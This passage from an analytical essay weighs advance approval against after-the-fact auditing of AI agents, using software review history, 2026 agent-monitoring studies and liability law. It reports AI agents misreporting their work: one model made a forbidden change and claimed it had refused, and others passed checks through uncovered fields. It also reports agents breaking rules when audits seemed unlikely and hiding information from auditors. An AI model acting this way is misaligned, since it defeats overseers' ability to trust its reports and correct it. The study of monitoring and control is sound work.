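Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied the system's effects using data from 17 language editions. They found that the system was very effective at keeping poor edits out of public view. They also found some evidence that it discouraged people without accounts from contributing, but its effects on the number and quality of contributions were moderate at most.

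Advance review prevented harm even where every edit was easy to undo, because a reader who has believed a false statement may never see the correction. It did less to change what people submitted. Its modest effect on the volume of contributions suggests that critics had overstated the risk of driving contributors away. Delay may matter more in software, though, because a programmer may need one change in place before starting the next, whereas a contributor who waits a day to see a corrected date loses very little.

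### Why Chromium stopped allowing review after merging

Google builds its Chrome browser from an open-source project called Chromium. For years, Chromium's programmers could mark a change "TBR", short for "to be reviewed", and merge it before the reviewer had read it. Chromium's *Code reviews* says that the reviewer still had to read the change, and that the author had to address any comments in a later change. Programmers were supposed to use TBR rarely, mostly to revert a recent change that had broken the software. The policy also allowed it for documentation and for mechanical edits, such as renaming a function across many files. An urgent deadline or a slow reviewer did not justify using it.

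Some of these later reviews had little value. In Charette (2018), *Changing policy for TBR of mechanical changes*, one Chromium developer had corrected the same kind of line in about 350 files. Another complained about having to notify perhaps 50 people, each responsible for a different part of the code, when renaming something they all used. Someone had already approved the main change, so the 50 people had almost nothing left to decide. The project agreed to let that person approve on their behalf.

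Chromium then abolished the exemption. According to Chromium's *Mandatory Code-Review and OWNERS*, the project planned to start with an audit in late 2020, in which software would automatically report every change that only its author had approved. The system blocked such changes from 24 March 2021, according to Chromium's *Mandatory Code-Review and Native OWNERS*. The audit gave programmers time to change their habits before the block could delay their work.

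In a brief public explanation, Chromium says that the bypasses affected the integrity of its source code and of the software built from it, and refers Google employees to internal announcements for more. It doesn't mention an attack or a rise in defects. Mukherjee (2021), in *Verified builds in Chrome Infra*, describes related checks on how Google turns Chrome's code into a finished program. The checks were meant to limit what a malicious employee, or an outsider using an employee's account, could do to the software. The same concern probably influenced the review policy, but Mukherjee doesn't discuss it.

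*Deploying Code* (Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues), a chapter of Google's book on secure systems, argues that requiring a second person to approve every change before it is merged prevents anyone from adding harmful code alone. The review has to be compulsory, because it won't deter an attacker who can skip it. Review after merging may catch an honest programmer's mistake before it does harm, but an attacker can time a change to reach users before anyone reviews it. Advance review still fails if two insiders cooperate, if an attacker controls several accounts, or if the reviewer approves code without understanding it.

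Chromium kept some ways around human review. A program called Rubber Stamper can approve changes that it can show to be harmless, such as an exact revert of a recent change. It can't give the separate approval required from someone responsible for that part of the code. If it could, anyone able to create a revert could quietly remove a security fix. Easy reverts are useful protection, but they can also be misused, so someone has to control who can use them. A few people can also bypass the system in an emergency.

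The new rule needed a correction within a year. Clinton (2022), in *Code-Review is no longer sticky when files are added/removed*, says there were reports of problematic changes being merged without review. A programmer could get approval for one version of a change, then upload another with different files, and the approval carried over. Chromium began requiring a new review whenever the list of files changed. The company could make the same mistake by approving an AI agent's plan and letting the agent add steps afterward.

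### When merging a change also releases it

Google tightened its rules for reviewing changes to its programming language Go in April 2022. Cox, who worked on Go at Google, announced in *upcoming code review requirement changes* (2022) that two Google employees would have to take part in every change, as its author or as reviewers, before it reached users. Many of Go's tools download the newest code directly from the shared copy, so merging a change released it. A review after merging would have left no time to fix a problem before the code was released. Google exempted two collections of Go files, for proposals and rough work, because they held no code that went to users.

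One approver, who could be an outsider, had to read the change closely enough to judge whether it was correct. The two Google employees could give a quicker approval, which meant that the change seemed reasonable and that they were confident it didn't introduce a security problem.

Outside contributors objected. Daniel Martí pointed out that Go's rule requiring two trusted votes already protected it against a single stolen account. Cox agreed, but said Google also had compliance reasons, which he couldn't explain. Security therefore explains why two people had to review a change before it was merged, but not why both had to work for Google.

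Martí also warned about delays, since most of the Google team worked in US time zones. If one of his changes waited six hours for approval and then broke something after it was merged, he might no longer be at his computer to fix it. Cox promised that the team would watch a list of changes waiting for Google's approval. In October, a contributor reported that a change had been on the list for three weeks.

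### Merging code that an AI agent wrote

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that built a product without writing any of its code by hand. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote about a million lines over five months. Three engineers, later seven, directed the work and merged roughly 1,500 changes, or 3.5 per engineer per day.

People on the team may review a change but don't have to, and few checks can block a merge. If an automated test fails only some of the time, the team often reruns it later instead of holding up the work. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can check, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He says the same policy would be irresponsible for a team that makes few changes.

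Kudrjavets and Rastogi found that companies commonly expect a first response to a review within 24 hours. If every change waited that long, seven engineers would have roughly 25 changes waiting at any time, and the agents would have to build new work on code that might still change. The changes were also large, averaging about 670 lines (a million lines over 1,500 changes). The median change on the open-source projects that Rigby and colleagues studied was 11 to 32 lines. An average and a median aren't directly comparable, but a reviewer at OpenAI would have had much more to read.

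The team still has code checked before it merges. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until they approve it. It can also start the program, reproduce a reported bug and confirm that the fix works. Automatic rules enforce the structure of the code, for example by preventing one part of the program from depending on another. The main change from ordinary practice is that machines do most of this review. People set the rules, judge the results, and step in when an agent asks for a decision. The classifier that replaced many permission prompts in Claude Code similarly shifted advance checks from people to a machine.

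Later correction deals mainly with the slower problem of bad patterns spreading as Codex copies them from existing code. The engineers first spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". As the code grew, this took too much time, so they wrote their preferences down as rules. Agents now regularly search the whole codebase for violations and propose corrections, most of which a person can review in under a minute. This kind of audit suits untidy code, which does little damage at first and remains visible until someone fixes it, but it would not suit a change that exposes customers' data.

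Lopopolo doesn't report how many merged changes contained defects, how many the team reverted, or how often the product failed. He estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but without those figures nobody can tell how much of the time saved went to repairs. The product was an internal test version with hundreds of users at OpenAI and some outside testers, so a fault could do less harm than one in software that handles the public's money. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know whether code built entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years.

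## Experiments on checking AI agents before, during and after a task

Lopopolo doesn't say how many faulty changes his team merged. Researchers who test agents on simulated tasks can count every failure, and can rerun an agent from just before a mistake with a different check. Several studies did this in 2026. Almost all used invented customers and files, so nobody lost money. The researchers studied failures they already knew how to score, and most of the reviewers were AI models, so the results are weak evidence of what a person would catch.

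### What a reviewer can see at each stage

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 methods of checking agents, from simple rules to language models. Before a run, a method receives only the agent's task and available tools. During the run it receives the steps so far, and afterward it receives the whole record.

| Stage | Question | Material | Trivial method | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
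| Before | Which permissions does the agent not need? | 1,187 agent set-ups | 0.601 | 0.695 |
| During | Will this run fail? | 376 coding runs | 0.483 | 0.818 |
| During | Will this run fail? | 660 customer-service runs | 0.498 | 0.645 |
| After | Did this run fail? | the same coding runs | 0.483 | 0.850 |
| After | Did this run fail? | the same customer-service runs | 0.498 | 0.665 |
| After | Which step caused the failure? | 126 failed runs | 0.119 | 0.452 |

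The scores in the first row combine how many unneeded permissions a method finds with how often its flags are right. For the questions about failure, the score is the chance that a method rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so guessing gives about 0.5. The last row gives the share of runs in which the method's first choice was the right step.

Zhao and colleagues don't rank the stages against one another, because each stage involves a different question and a different scale. Scores of 0.695 before a run and 0.452 afterward therefore don't mean that early checks work better. Some scores also depend on how the researchers built the test. In one of the six collections of set-ups, the permission the agent needs always comes first, so a rule that flags every other permission gets a perfect score without reading any of them.

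The fairest comparison gives the same method increasing portions of the same coding runs. One method scored 0.742 after a quarter of the run and 0.804 at the end. These scores are weaker support for early checks than they seem, because the early score may partly reflect run length. Failed runs in this collection tend to be short, so a quarter of one is also short, and a method that looked only at size scored 0.794 at the quarter mark. A live reviewer couldn't use this clue, because nobody knows in advance how long a run will be. On the customer-service runs, no method reached 0.70 even with the complete record.

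### Intervening once, or diagnosing the failure afterward

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated online shop where agents issue refunds, cancel orders, adjust stock and email customers. A typical task is to compensate a customer for late deliveries, which means finding the current policy among outdated ones and subtracting earlier refunds. A program then checks the result to the cent.

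They test a diagnosis by replaying the run:

1. The diagnosing model names one step of a failed run and one action to replace it.
2. The software restores the shop to its state just before that step and carries out the new action.
3. The original agent continues alone, five times.
4. The software repeats the process with the agent's original action, as a placebo.

The score is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the placebo. The placebo matters because agents restarted at a random step with no correction still succeeded 27.7% of the time.

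When a model diagnoses a run afterward, the failure is already known and the model can choose any step. A live supervisor has to act before the outcome is known. It sees each irreversible action before it happens and may replace one action per run. The live test covered 62 runs that would have failed without intervention and 25 that would have succeeded.

| Model | Gain in failing runs, live | Gain in the same runs, diagnosing afterward | Sound runs interrupted, out of 25 |
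|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 points | 47.1 points | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | not tested | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 32.3 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 37.1 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 45.2 | 3 |

The supervisors stepped in on at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so they usually detected a problem but often chose an action that didn't fix it. Interrupting runs that were going well did almost no harm, mostly because the supervisor sent a refund or email itself and the agent then carried on. Average success in those runs changed by less than one point.

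A wrong correction can make an agent do worse. In one failed run, the agent's only fault was in the email to the customer. Seven of the 13 diagnosing models corrected the email, and the agent then succeeded all five times. Another model instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier, and the agent then failed all five times, although it had succeeded in three of the five placebo runs.

Failures made up 71% of the test runs, far more than in most businesses. If 1% of the company's 10,000 daily plans were faulty, a supervisor that interrupted 8% of sound plans, as Gemini did, would interrupt nearly 800 of them a day to catch at most 100 faulty ones. That might be tolerable if the supervisor only replaced an action, but not if a person had to review each interruption.

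Models that diagnosed past failures well weren't always good at intervening during a run. Three of the four models tested in both roles did about equally well in each, but GPT-6.1 Sol did 14.5 points worse when intervening live. It tended to step in early and make the agent read a document, after which the agent could still make the same mistake. A company should therefore test a supervisor on live runs before using it for them, even if it explains past failures well.

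The scores for later diagnosis also depend on rewinding the shop. A real company can't do that, so a late diagnosis mainly helps it improve the next run.

### What an agent does after a refusal

Checking every action automatically takes very little time. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that a program that inspects tool calls before they run added a median of 8.3 milliseconds and refused 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At the company, that refusal rate would produce about 120 false rejections a day if each plan were a single call. The effect of a refusal depends on what the agent does next.

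*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as *CatchBench*, compares two kinds of approval gate. When a stopping gate blocks an action, the run ends, while a retry gate lets the agent try something else.

Before installing either kind of gate, a company might search its old logs for actions the gate would have refused. This works for a stopping gate if the logs show when any harm happened, because harm before the stop still counts. In one test, logs with that timing could establish that at most 6.4% of runs would cause harm, while the best limit available without it was 15.9%. The logs aren't enough for a retry gate, because they don't record what the agent does after a refusal.

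The researchers tested two retry gates on an agent that ran commands on an isolated computer. They had logs of 7,200 runs without a gate and counted a run as harmful if the agent broke a stated rule. The stricter gate would have refused something in 41% of the runs, and the more lenient one in 14%.

| Share of runs with harm | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 34.5% | 34.5% |
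| If every refusal ended the run | 24.4% | 10.0% |
| Range compatible with the logs | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Estimate from rerunning the blocked runs | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Result with the gate in use | 28.8% | 16.5% |

If refusals had ended the runs, the lenient gate would have cut harm by about 10 percentage points. Retries removed more than 40% of that benefit. A company with a 25% limit on harm would have approved the lenient gate based on its old logs, then exceeded the limit in use. The strict gate's range extends above the figure with no gate because an agent might respond to a refusal by doing something worse than it first proposed.

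For the estimates in the fourth row, the researchers restored each blocked run from a saved copy of the computer's state at the point of refusal and let the agent continue. This took 15% as many agent calls as testing both gates live and led to the right decision about each gate.

Predictions from old logs can also be wrong if the agent learns about the gate. When the researchers announced it in the agent's instructions, more runs ended early than expected from the logs. The logs are even less useful after a change of model, as a new model reproduced none of 99 logged runs.

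### When the software ignores the reviewer

A reviewer's answer has no effect unless the software acts on it. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports several tests of this. In 300 trials, three language models never carried out an action the reviewer had refused, and they completed 293 of 300 approved tasks, but the software around the models did worse.

n8n is a tool that people use to link apps and AI models into automatic workflows. Of 59 public n8n workflows with an approval step, four went ahead after the reviewer chose "Reject". Three of those never looked at the answer, and the fourth recorded the rejected item as approved. The researchers picked workflows that they could interpret, so this 7% isn't a reliable estimate for n8n in general.

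CrewAI, a framework for building agents, had the opposite fault. When it resumed certain paused tasks, it kept the record of the reviewer's approval but failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions.

An approval can also go out of date. In a simulated bank, a reviewer approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used up the reserve, and the software made the transfer anyway in all four trials. A company that queues approved payments could have the same problem unless it rechecks the conditions just before sending each one.

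### Five classes of reversibility

A company can reserve approval for actions that it couldn't undo, but it needs a way to recognise them. Waghmare and Sufi label their five classes R0 to R4 and suggest a rule for each:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state | Act, then tell someone |
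| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask first, or use an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person's help or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the action or make up for it | Never act without approval |

The classifier contains no language model. It looks up the tool in a register, which gives the class of the tool's most serious effect. It then checks the details of the call against a list of rules that can lower the class. For example, a file editor in preview mode changes nothing, so the call drops to R0. If the register doesn't list the tool, the classifier can use the toolmaker's own description, provided the company trusts it. Otherwise, the classifier assumes R4.

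The program followed its rules in all 738 checks, but this doesn't measure accuracy because the researchers derived the expected answers from the same rules. Sufi's low rate of agreement with the register's labels suggests that those labels are much less certain. Toolmakers' descriptions led to a different class for 118 of the 481 tools that the researchers could compare. Independent experts haven't classified the tools, so the true error rate is unknown.

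The policy would also require many approvals. Waghmare and Sufi applied it to recordings of 1,209 ordinary runs by an older Claude model. It would have paused 1,904 of 8,761 calls, or 22%. Only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without an approval prompt. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after dozens of approval prompts, so a company would probably need to make more actions restorable before it could rely on people to review the rest.

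### When a simple undo fails

Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, describes a system that saves a snapshot of a file, setting or database before the agent overwrites or deletes it. If someone later finds that the action was wrong, the system can restore the old version. Restoring a snapshot doesn't unsend an email or undo a request to another company's service, so Fokou recommends human approval for irreversible actions that reach outside the system.

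Restoring a snapshot can also cause damage inside the system. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved file erased a colleague's later edit. A more careful method in the same tests compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. If the colleague had edited a different paragraph, the method removed only the agent's change. If the agent and the colleague had edited the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

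Other kinds of undo failed too:

- An agent committed a change to a code project, and a colleague then added another. The command to undo the latest commit removed the colleague's from the project's history and left the agent's in place.
- An agent created a database table, and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table also deleted the row. The database then looked just as it had before the agent acted, so a comparison with the original would have found nothing wrong.
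- An agent closed a browser tab that contained unsaved text. Reopening the tab brought back text from a plain box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a formatted editor was lost in all three.

The researchers chose these cases to look for weaknesses, so the cases don't show how often undo fails in practice. But in the first two, the danger came from other people's later work, which would usually build up between an error and an audit.

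### Asking an agent to repair its own error

An auditor who finds a fault could send the agent back to fix it. For *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made by themselves in simulated customer service and other software. They restored each task to the moment after the error and let up to 12 models continue. A full recovery required the model to correct the error, leave other protected data alone and finish the task. In tasks with a customer, the model also had to tell the customer what had happened.

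The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did this 16% of the time without help and 27% with a repair plan. Some errors could not be fixed, but even among those with a known fix, the best result with a plan was 54%. Telling most models that there had been an error, or even which step was wrong, made almost no difference. An audit report that identifies the wrong step may therefore achieve little unless it also explains how to fix the error.

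An agent can finish a task without repairing an earlier error. In one of the three test environments, 84 runs passed the final check, but 40 of them still contained the original error. In some of those 40, the agent had left a duplicate payment in place.

In 30 runs, Dokme and colleagues also looked for the moment when each error became impossible to fix. They could identify that moment for nine errors, all of which became unfixable as soon as the agent took the faulty action. Another 14 errors were still fixable at the end of the run. Only a check before the action would have helped with the nine, but a check at the end would have been early enough for the 14. The study found no errors that could be fixed at first but became unfixable later in the run. However, simulated tasks rarely include the things that cause this, such as a bank's deadline for recalling a transfer or a customer who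 spends the money.

### Sampling what agents do

Many companies test an agent before they deploy it, but Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, shows that one successful test is weak evidence that an agent is safe. Khurdi ran nine models through simulated office tasks, repeating each at least eight times, and compared the database before and after each run. No model did damage in every run of any task. In the main set of models, 13 combinations of model and task sometimes led to damage, and a single run would have missed it 80% of the time on average. The most capable model did damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task, so a tester would need about 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Khurdi designed the tasks to make damage fairly frequent but not certain, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work.

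The study also shows that auditors need to check more than the agent's own account. In 12 of 16 runs of one task, an older open model made a forbidden change and then reported that it had refused. On the same task, the simulator's success check passed 18 of 20 harmful runs by three other models because those models had changed fields that the check didn't cover.

An auditor who often misses faults needs a much larger sample. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which proposes random audits of companies that sell access to AI models, gives an example in which 10% of answers are dishonest but a test detects only 1% of those. Each audited answer then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider, so by the rule of three, auditing about 3,000 answers gives a 95% chance of catching the provider, however many answers it gives in total.

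Actual audits of AI work can be small. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that finds research papers and extracts their results. After finishing the system, its developers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. They also had a model from a different company audit the agents' work, and it found no wrong figures in 30 papers. Even if that model never misses an error, up to about 10% of all the papers could still contain one.

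Auditors can also check part of a run while it is under way. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BRA-Audit* on groups of agents that pass work to one another, in which they had made some agents unreliable. Their method audits a limited number of points, favouring work that many later steps depend on and agents it has not checked recently. If it finds a fault, it blocks the affected work and redoes only that part.

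| | Average score | Text processed, in thousands of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No unreliable agents | 0.816 | 26.7 |
| Unreliable agents, no audit | 0.441 | 39.5 |
| Agents checked in every round | 0.836 | 65.8 |
| Selected points checked | 0.821 | 54.5 |

Checking selected points restored all of the lost performance with 17% less text than checking every round. It still used twice as much text as a group of reliable agents with no audit.

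## How reversibility, maximum harm and discovery decide the choice

Neither approval nor auditing did better in all ten cases. Medicare reduced ambulance rides far more by authorising them in advance than by suing companies later, but its audits of hospital stays after payment also worked well. Reviewers corrected more radiotherapy plans before treatment began, but knew more about which antibiotic a patient needed two or three days into it. Five features of the cases help to explain these differences:

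| Case | Can anyone undo the harm? | Worst single loss | Detection delay against recovery window | Who notices without an audit? | Does the threat of a penalty work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents in use | Sometimes, but not leaked data | Loss of a whole system | Weeks or months, often too late | Often nobody | On developers; unclear for agents |
| Factory goods | Usually, by replacement | Small, except for vital parts | No delay if the factory holds the lot | Buyers, when a part fails | Yes, if suppliers pay for returns |
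| Payments | Partly, by reclaiming money | The largest payment | Months for an annual audit; an instant payment takes seconds | People who get too little | Yes, if findings lead to penalties |
| Tax | Mostly, with interest | The tax owed | Over a year, usually still in time | Nobody, for cash income | Yes, if the taxpayer has assets |
| Nuclear material | Only before there is a weapon | A nuclear explosion | One-month goal; conversion can take 7–10 days | Perhaps nobody | Sometimes |
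| Health insurance | Payments yes, missed care often no | A patient's health | In time for a hospital, too late for a closed company | Patients who are refused care | On hospitals; hardly on short-lived companies |
| Hospital treatment | Only the part still to come | A death | Days; some courses end sooner | Rarely the patient | Little, as most faults are honest mistakes |
| Past medical cases | Rarely | A death | Usually too late for that patient | Staff, for some of the harm | Little, though feedback can teach |
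| Software changes | The code yes, its effects often no | Harm to every user | Hours; the window often closes at release | Users, if the fault is visible | On attackers, if they can't skip review |
| Simulated agents | Yes, by resetting the task | Nothing real | 9 of 23 errors became unfixable at once | The scoring program | Mixed results |

Reversibility doesn't explain the results by itself, because it also matters whether someone finds the error while there is still time to act on it. Tax and ambulance fees both involve money that can be repaid, but the tax authority can usually still find the taxpayer, while the ambulance company may have closed. A nuclear explosion is irreversible, yet inspectors rely mainly on audits because a government needs time to turn stolen material into a bomb.

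### What each choice costs

A simple formula combines most of these features. Suppose a plan has a probability *q* of containing a fault that causes harm *H*. Approval costs *a* per plan, including delay and false rejections, and catches a share *s* of the faults. The average cost per plan is then

*a* + (1 − *s*)*qH*.

An audit costs *c* per plan examined. Auditors examine a fraction *f* of plans and recognise a share *m* of the faults they see, so they find any given fault with probability *fm*. Someone else discovers it with probability *u*. If these discoveries are independent, the chance that anyone finds the fault is

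*D* = 1 − (1 − *fm*)(1 − *u*).

Once someone finds the fault, the company can undo a share *r* of the harm. The average cost of auditing is therefore *fc* + (1 − *Dr*)*qH*, and approval is cheaper when

*qH*(*s* − *Dr*) > *a* − *fc*.

The left side is the extra harm that approval avoids, and the right side is the extra cost of checking.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the company's plans is faulty (*q* = 0.001), and that approval and auditing both cost $5 per plan reviewed. Approval catches 80% of faults. Auditors read 5% of plans and recognise 90% of the faults they see, and the company can undo 90% of the harm it finds out about. If the company produces 10,000 plans a day, about 10 are faulty. Approval costs $50,000 a day and stops eight of the faulty plans. The audit costs $2,500 a day and finds about one every two days.

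If nobody else notices the errors (*u* = 0), *D* is only 4.5%, and approval is cheaper once a faulty plan causes more than about $6,250 of harm. That threshold assumes attentive reviewers, and it would rise to about $50,000 if they caught only 13.6% of faults, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command.

If other people report 90% of errors (*u* = 0.9), *D* rises to about 90%, and the company recovers 81% of the harm without approving any plans beforehand. Approval stops only 80%, so by this formula it is never worthwhile, however large the harm.

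That last result assumes that every fault an approver misses is a total loss. In practice, the people who report errors under the audit system would report those faults too. With their reports included, approval costs *a* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *ur*)*qH*, and it is cheaper than auditing when a faulty plan does more than about $32,000 of harm. Other people's reports still raise the threshold about fivefold.

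### Undoing only what someone finds

The corrected formula also shows how little reversibility helps when errors are silent. The table gives the harm per faulty plan above which approval is cheaper:

| Share of discovered harm that the company can undo | Nobody else notices errors | Others report 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5,940 | $5,940 |
| Half | $6,110 | $10,850 |
| 90% | $6,250 | $32,100 |
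| All | $6,290 | $62,900 |

If nobody else notices errors, making all of them fully reversible raises the threshold by only about $350, because the company never learns of 95.5% of them. But if other people report most errors, this raises it more than tenfold. A company that spends money on backups and refund procedures therefore also needs a way to learn about the errors they could reverse.

If staff audited every plan the next day, while the company could still undo 90% of the harm, 19% of the harm would remain, compared with 20% under approval. Review would cost the same. On these numbers, the main weakness of the 5% audit is that nobody reads the other 95% of plans, not that the review happens after execution. That would change if the company could no longer undo the harm by the next day.

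By the formula, if errors are silent, a 5% audit is the cheapest option only when a faulty plan does between about $6,170 and $6,250 of harm. Below that range it is cheaper to check nothing, and above it to require approval for every plan, much as Deming's all-or-none rule would suggest. The main reason to run a small audit must therefore be its effect on the plans that reviewers don't read.

### When audits reduce the number of faults

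Suppose audits lower the fault rate by a share *d*, through deterrence or by showing the company what to fix. With silent errors, the cost of auditing becomes *fc* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *Dr*)*qH*. If *d* is 50%, approval is cheaper only when a faulty plan does more than about $17,000 of harm. If *d* is above about 79%, approval is never cheaper, no matter how much harm a faulty plan does.

If auditing removes a tenth of the remaining faults each month, removing 79% of the faults takes about 15 months. The company might therefore approve plans before execution at first and move to auditing as faults become rare, as Medicare lets home health agencies do.

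The calculation assumes that nobody learns anything from approving plans, which favours audits. A reviewer who refuses a plan also discovers a fault and can report it to whoever maintains the agent, though an audit may reveal more kinds of fault. The real value of *d* varies a lot. Medicare's audits changed admissions that nobody examined, while specialists who phoned Dutch urologists had no clear effect on the treatment of other patients.

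### Losses that an average hides

Average costs can mislead when a single loss would ruin the company. Suppose 1,000 of the daily plans are payments, and one payment in a million would wipe out the company's $4 million in reserves. The expected loss is $4 per payment. Approval would cost $5 per payment and prevent 80% of that loss, or $3.20, so under the formula the company should let the payments run. But over a year the company would have a 31% chance of ruin without approval and a 7% chance with it. Its owners could reasonably pay more than the expected loss to reduce that risk.

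The company also has no good way to measure a fault rate of one in a million, and even careful approval leaves a 7% chance of ruin. It would do better to lower the maximum harm, for example by keeping most of its reserves in an account that the agent can't use. If nobody can put an upper limit on *H*, the formula gives no useful answer, because the result depends entirely on a guess.

Small losses can mislead in the opposite way, because they add up. If the agent overpays 4,000 refunds a day by $2 each, no single error is worth a $5 review, but the company loses $8,000 a day. A random audit of 500 plans would include about 200 of these refunds, so it is a good way to find the fault, provided auditors recognise a $2 overpayment as an error.

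In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people want, argues that correcting an AI afterward is enough when the stakes are low. He calls a situation low-stakes if no single decision or small group of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behaviour over a long period. They can then train the AI on the decisions it makes, and it will adapt before its mistakes add up to much.

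His formal version has a limit that resembles maximum harm and another that resembles detection delay. Let *ρ* be the most that one decision can change the outcome, and *k* the number of decisions the AI makes before its developers can train it on the results. Over *T* decisions, the aim is to keep the total loss, compared with an AI that does what people want, within a fixed multiple of

*ρk*√*T*.

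If *T* quadruples, this limit doubles, so the average loss per decision halves. But the limit is useful only if *ρk*, the damage the AI can do before anyone corrects it, is small compared with everything at stake. An agent that makes 10,000 refunds of up to $30 between daily corrections can lose at most $300,000. With payments of up to $5,000, the maximum loss is $50 million.

The guarantee holds for simple learning problems, and Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but doesn't prove it. The argument also assumes that the people training the AI can tell good decisions from bad ones, and that the AI can't quickly corrupt its training or take control of resources. Even then, auditors could read every decision and find nothing wrong, because, as he warns, a situation could get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand.

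### Shavell on rules in advance and liability afterward

The law faces a similar choice between requiring precautions in advance and making people pay for harm afterward. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four things that determine which works better:

- Who knows more about the risk. If the people doing an activity understand it better than a regulator does, liability lets them decide which precautions are worthwhile.
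- Whether they could pay for the harm. Someone with $10,000 has little reason to worry about the difference between causing $100,000 of harm and $1 million.
- Whether they might escape a lawsuit, because nobody can trace the harm or each victim loses too little to sue.
- What it costs to run each system. Courts act only after harm has occurred, while regulators have to check people who never cause any.

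The second and third points favour rules set in advance, and the fourth usually favours liability. The second helps explain why Medicare's audits influenced hospitals, while lawsuits did little to stop ambulance companies.

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, also from 1983, Shavell argues for using both. In his example, parties could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Each party knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only the range, so it must set one standard for everyone. Under regulation alone, the best standard requires each party to spend $86.12 on precautions, which is too much for the least dangerous parties and too little for the most dangerous.

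If each party has $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, the best spending requirement falls to $70, because fear of a lawsuit already makes nearly everyone spend more than that. The requirement affects only parties that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm. If parties have only $60,000 and victims sue half the time, the best requirement is again $86.12 and liability adds nothing.

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. People can't be sure what standard a court will apply, so they may take too little care, and a minimum safety standard set in advance can correct this. The paper notes that US law often combines advance regulation with liability. A drug company must test a new drug before selling it and can still be liable if the drug harms someone. By the same reasoning, our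 company could require every plan to pass a few basic checks and also make the agent's vendor pay for faults that auditors find later. The advance checks could then be lighter than if the company relied on them alone.

Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, adds that checks are cheaper when harm triggers them. A sprinkler system costs a restaurant $2,000 and lowers the risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%. Checking a restaurant for sprinklers costs $500. If the fine for having none is $100,000, inspectors must visit at least 2% of restaurants to make installation worthwhile, at an average cost of $10 per restaurant. If a court checks only after a fire, a restaurant without sprinklers faces a 4% chance of paying $100,000, so it installs them. The risk of fire is then only 1%, so checking costs an average of $5 per restaurant.

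The saving arises because someone who takes the precaution is less likely to face a check, whereas random inspections continue at the same rate however well people behave. Shavell says this applies to checks before and after harm in general, not only to lawsuits. A company can apply it by having staff read a plan whenever a customer complains. It still needs random audits, because an overpaid refund, unlike a fire, is easy to miss and customers don't complain about it. The threat of a later check is also weak against anyone who can't pay for the harm. A restaurant owner with only $10,000 would expect to lose $400 by leaving out the sprinklers, so wouldn't spend the $2,000 to install them.

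### Whether penalties work on AI

Shavell's restaurant owner cares about losing money. A fine on the company that runs an AI agent takes nothing from the agent, although the agent may consider the fine when it chooses what to do.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants. A state rule required certified suppliers, the cheapest of which cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the instructions stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no penalty, ten models obeyed every time. When told that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed 34% of the time, down from 100%. Its compliance returned to 100% when the fine was large and an audit likely. Three other models (GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick) obeyed this firmly worded rule at least 90% of the time at every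 level of penalty.

 

Okamoto and her colleagues liken the drop in compliance to a known effect in people. When a daycare centre began fining parents for late pickups, more parents came late, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. Each figure for a single model and condition rests on at most 25 trials, and several of the models are now old. But the results are a good reason not to assume that telling an agent about rare audits will make it more careful.

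An agent may also fail to work out what an audit rule implies. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose between truthful and misleading reports. When the researchers listed each choice's payoff, the models nearly always chose the highest. They hid information if the audit rule rewarded hiding it, and told the truth if the chance of an audit didn't depend on their report. When the models had to infer the payoffs from a description of the rule, they chose the truth much less often. A company therefore shouldn't use an agent's own account of its work to decide which plans auditors read.

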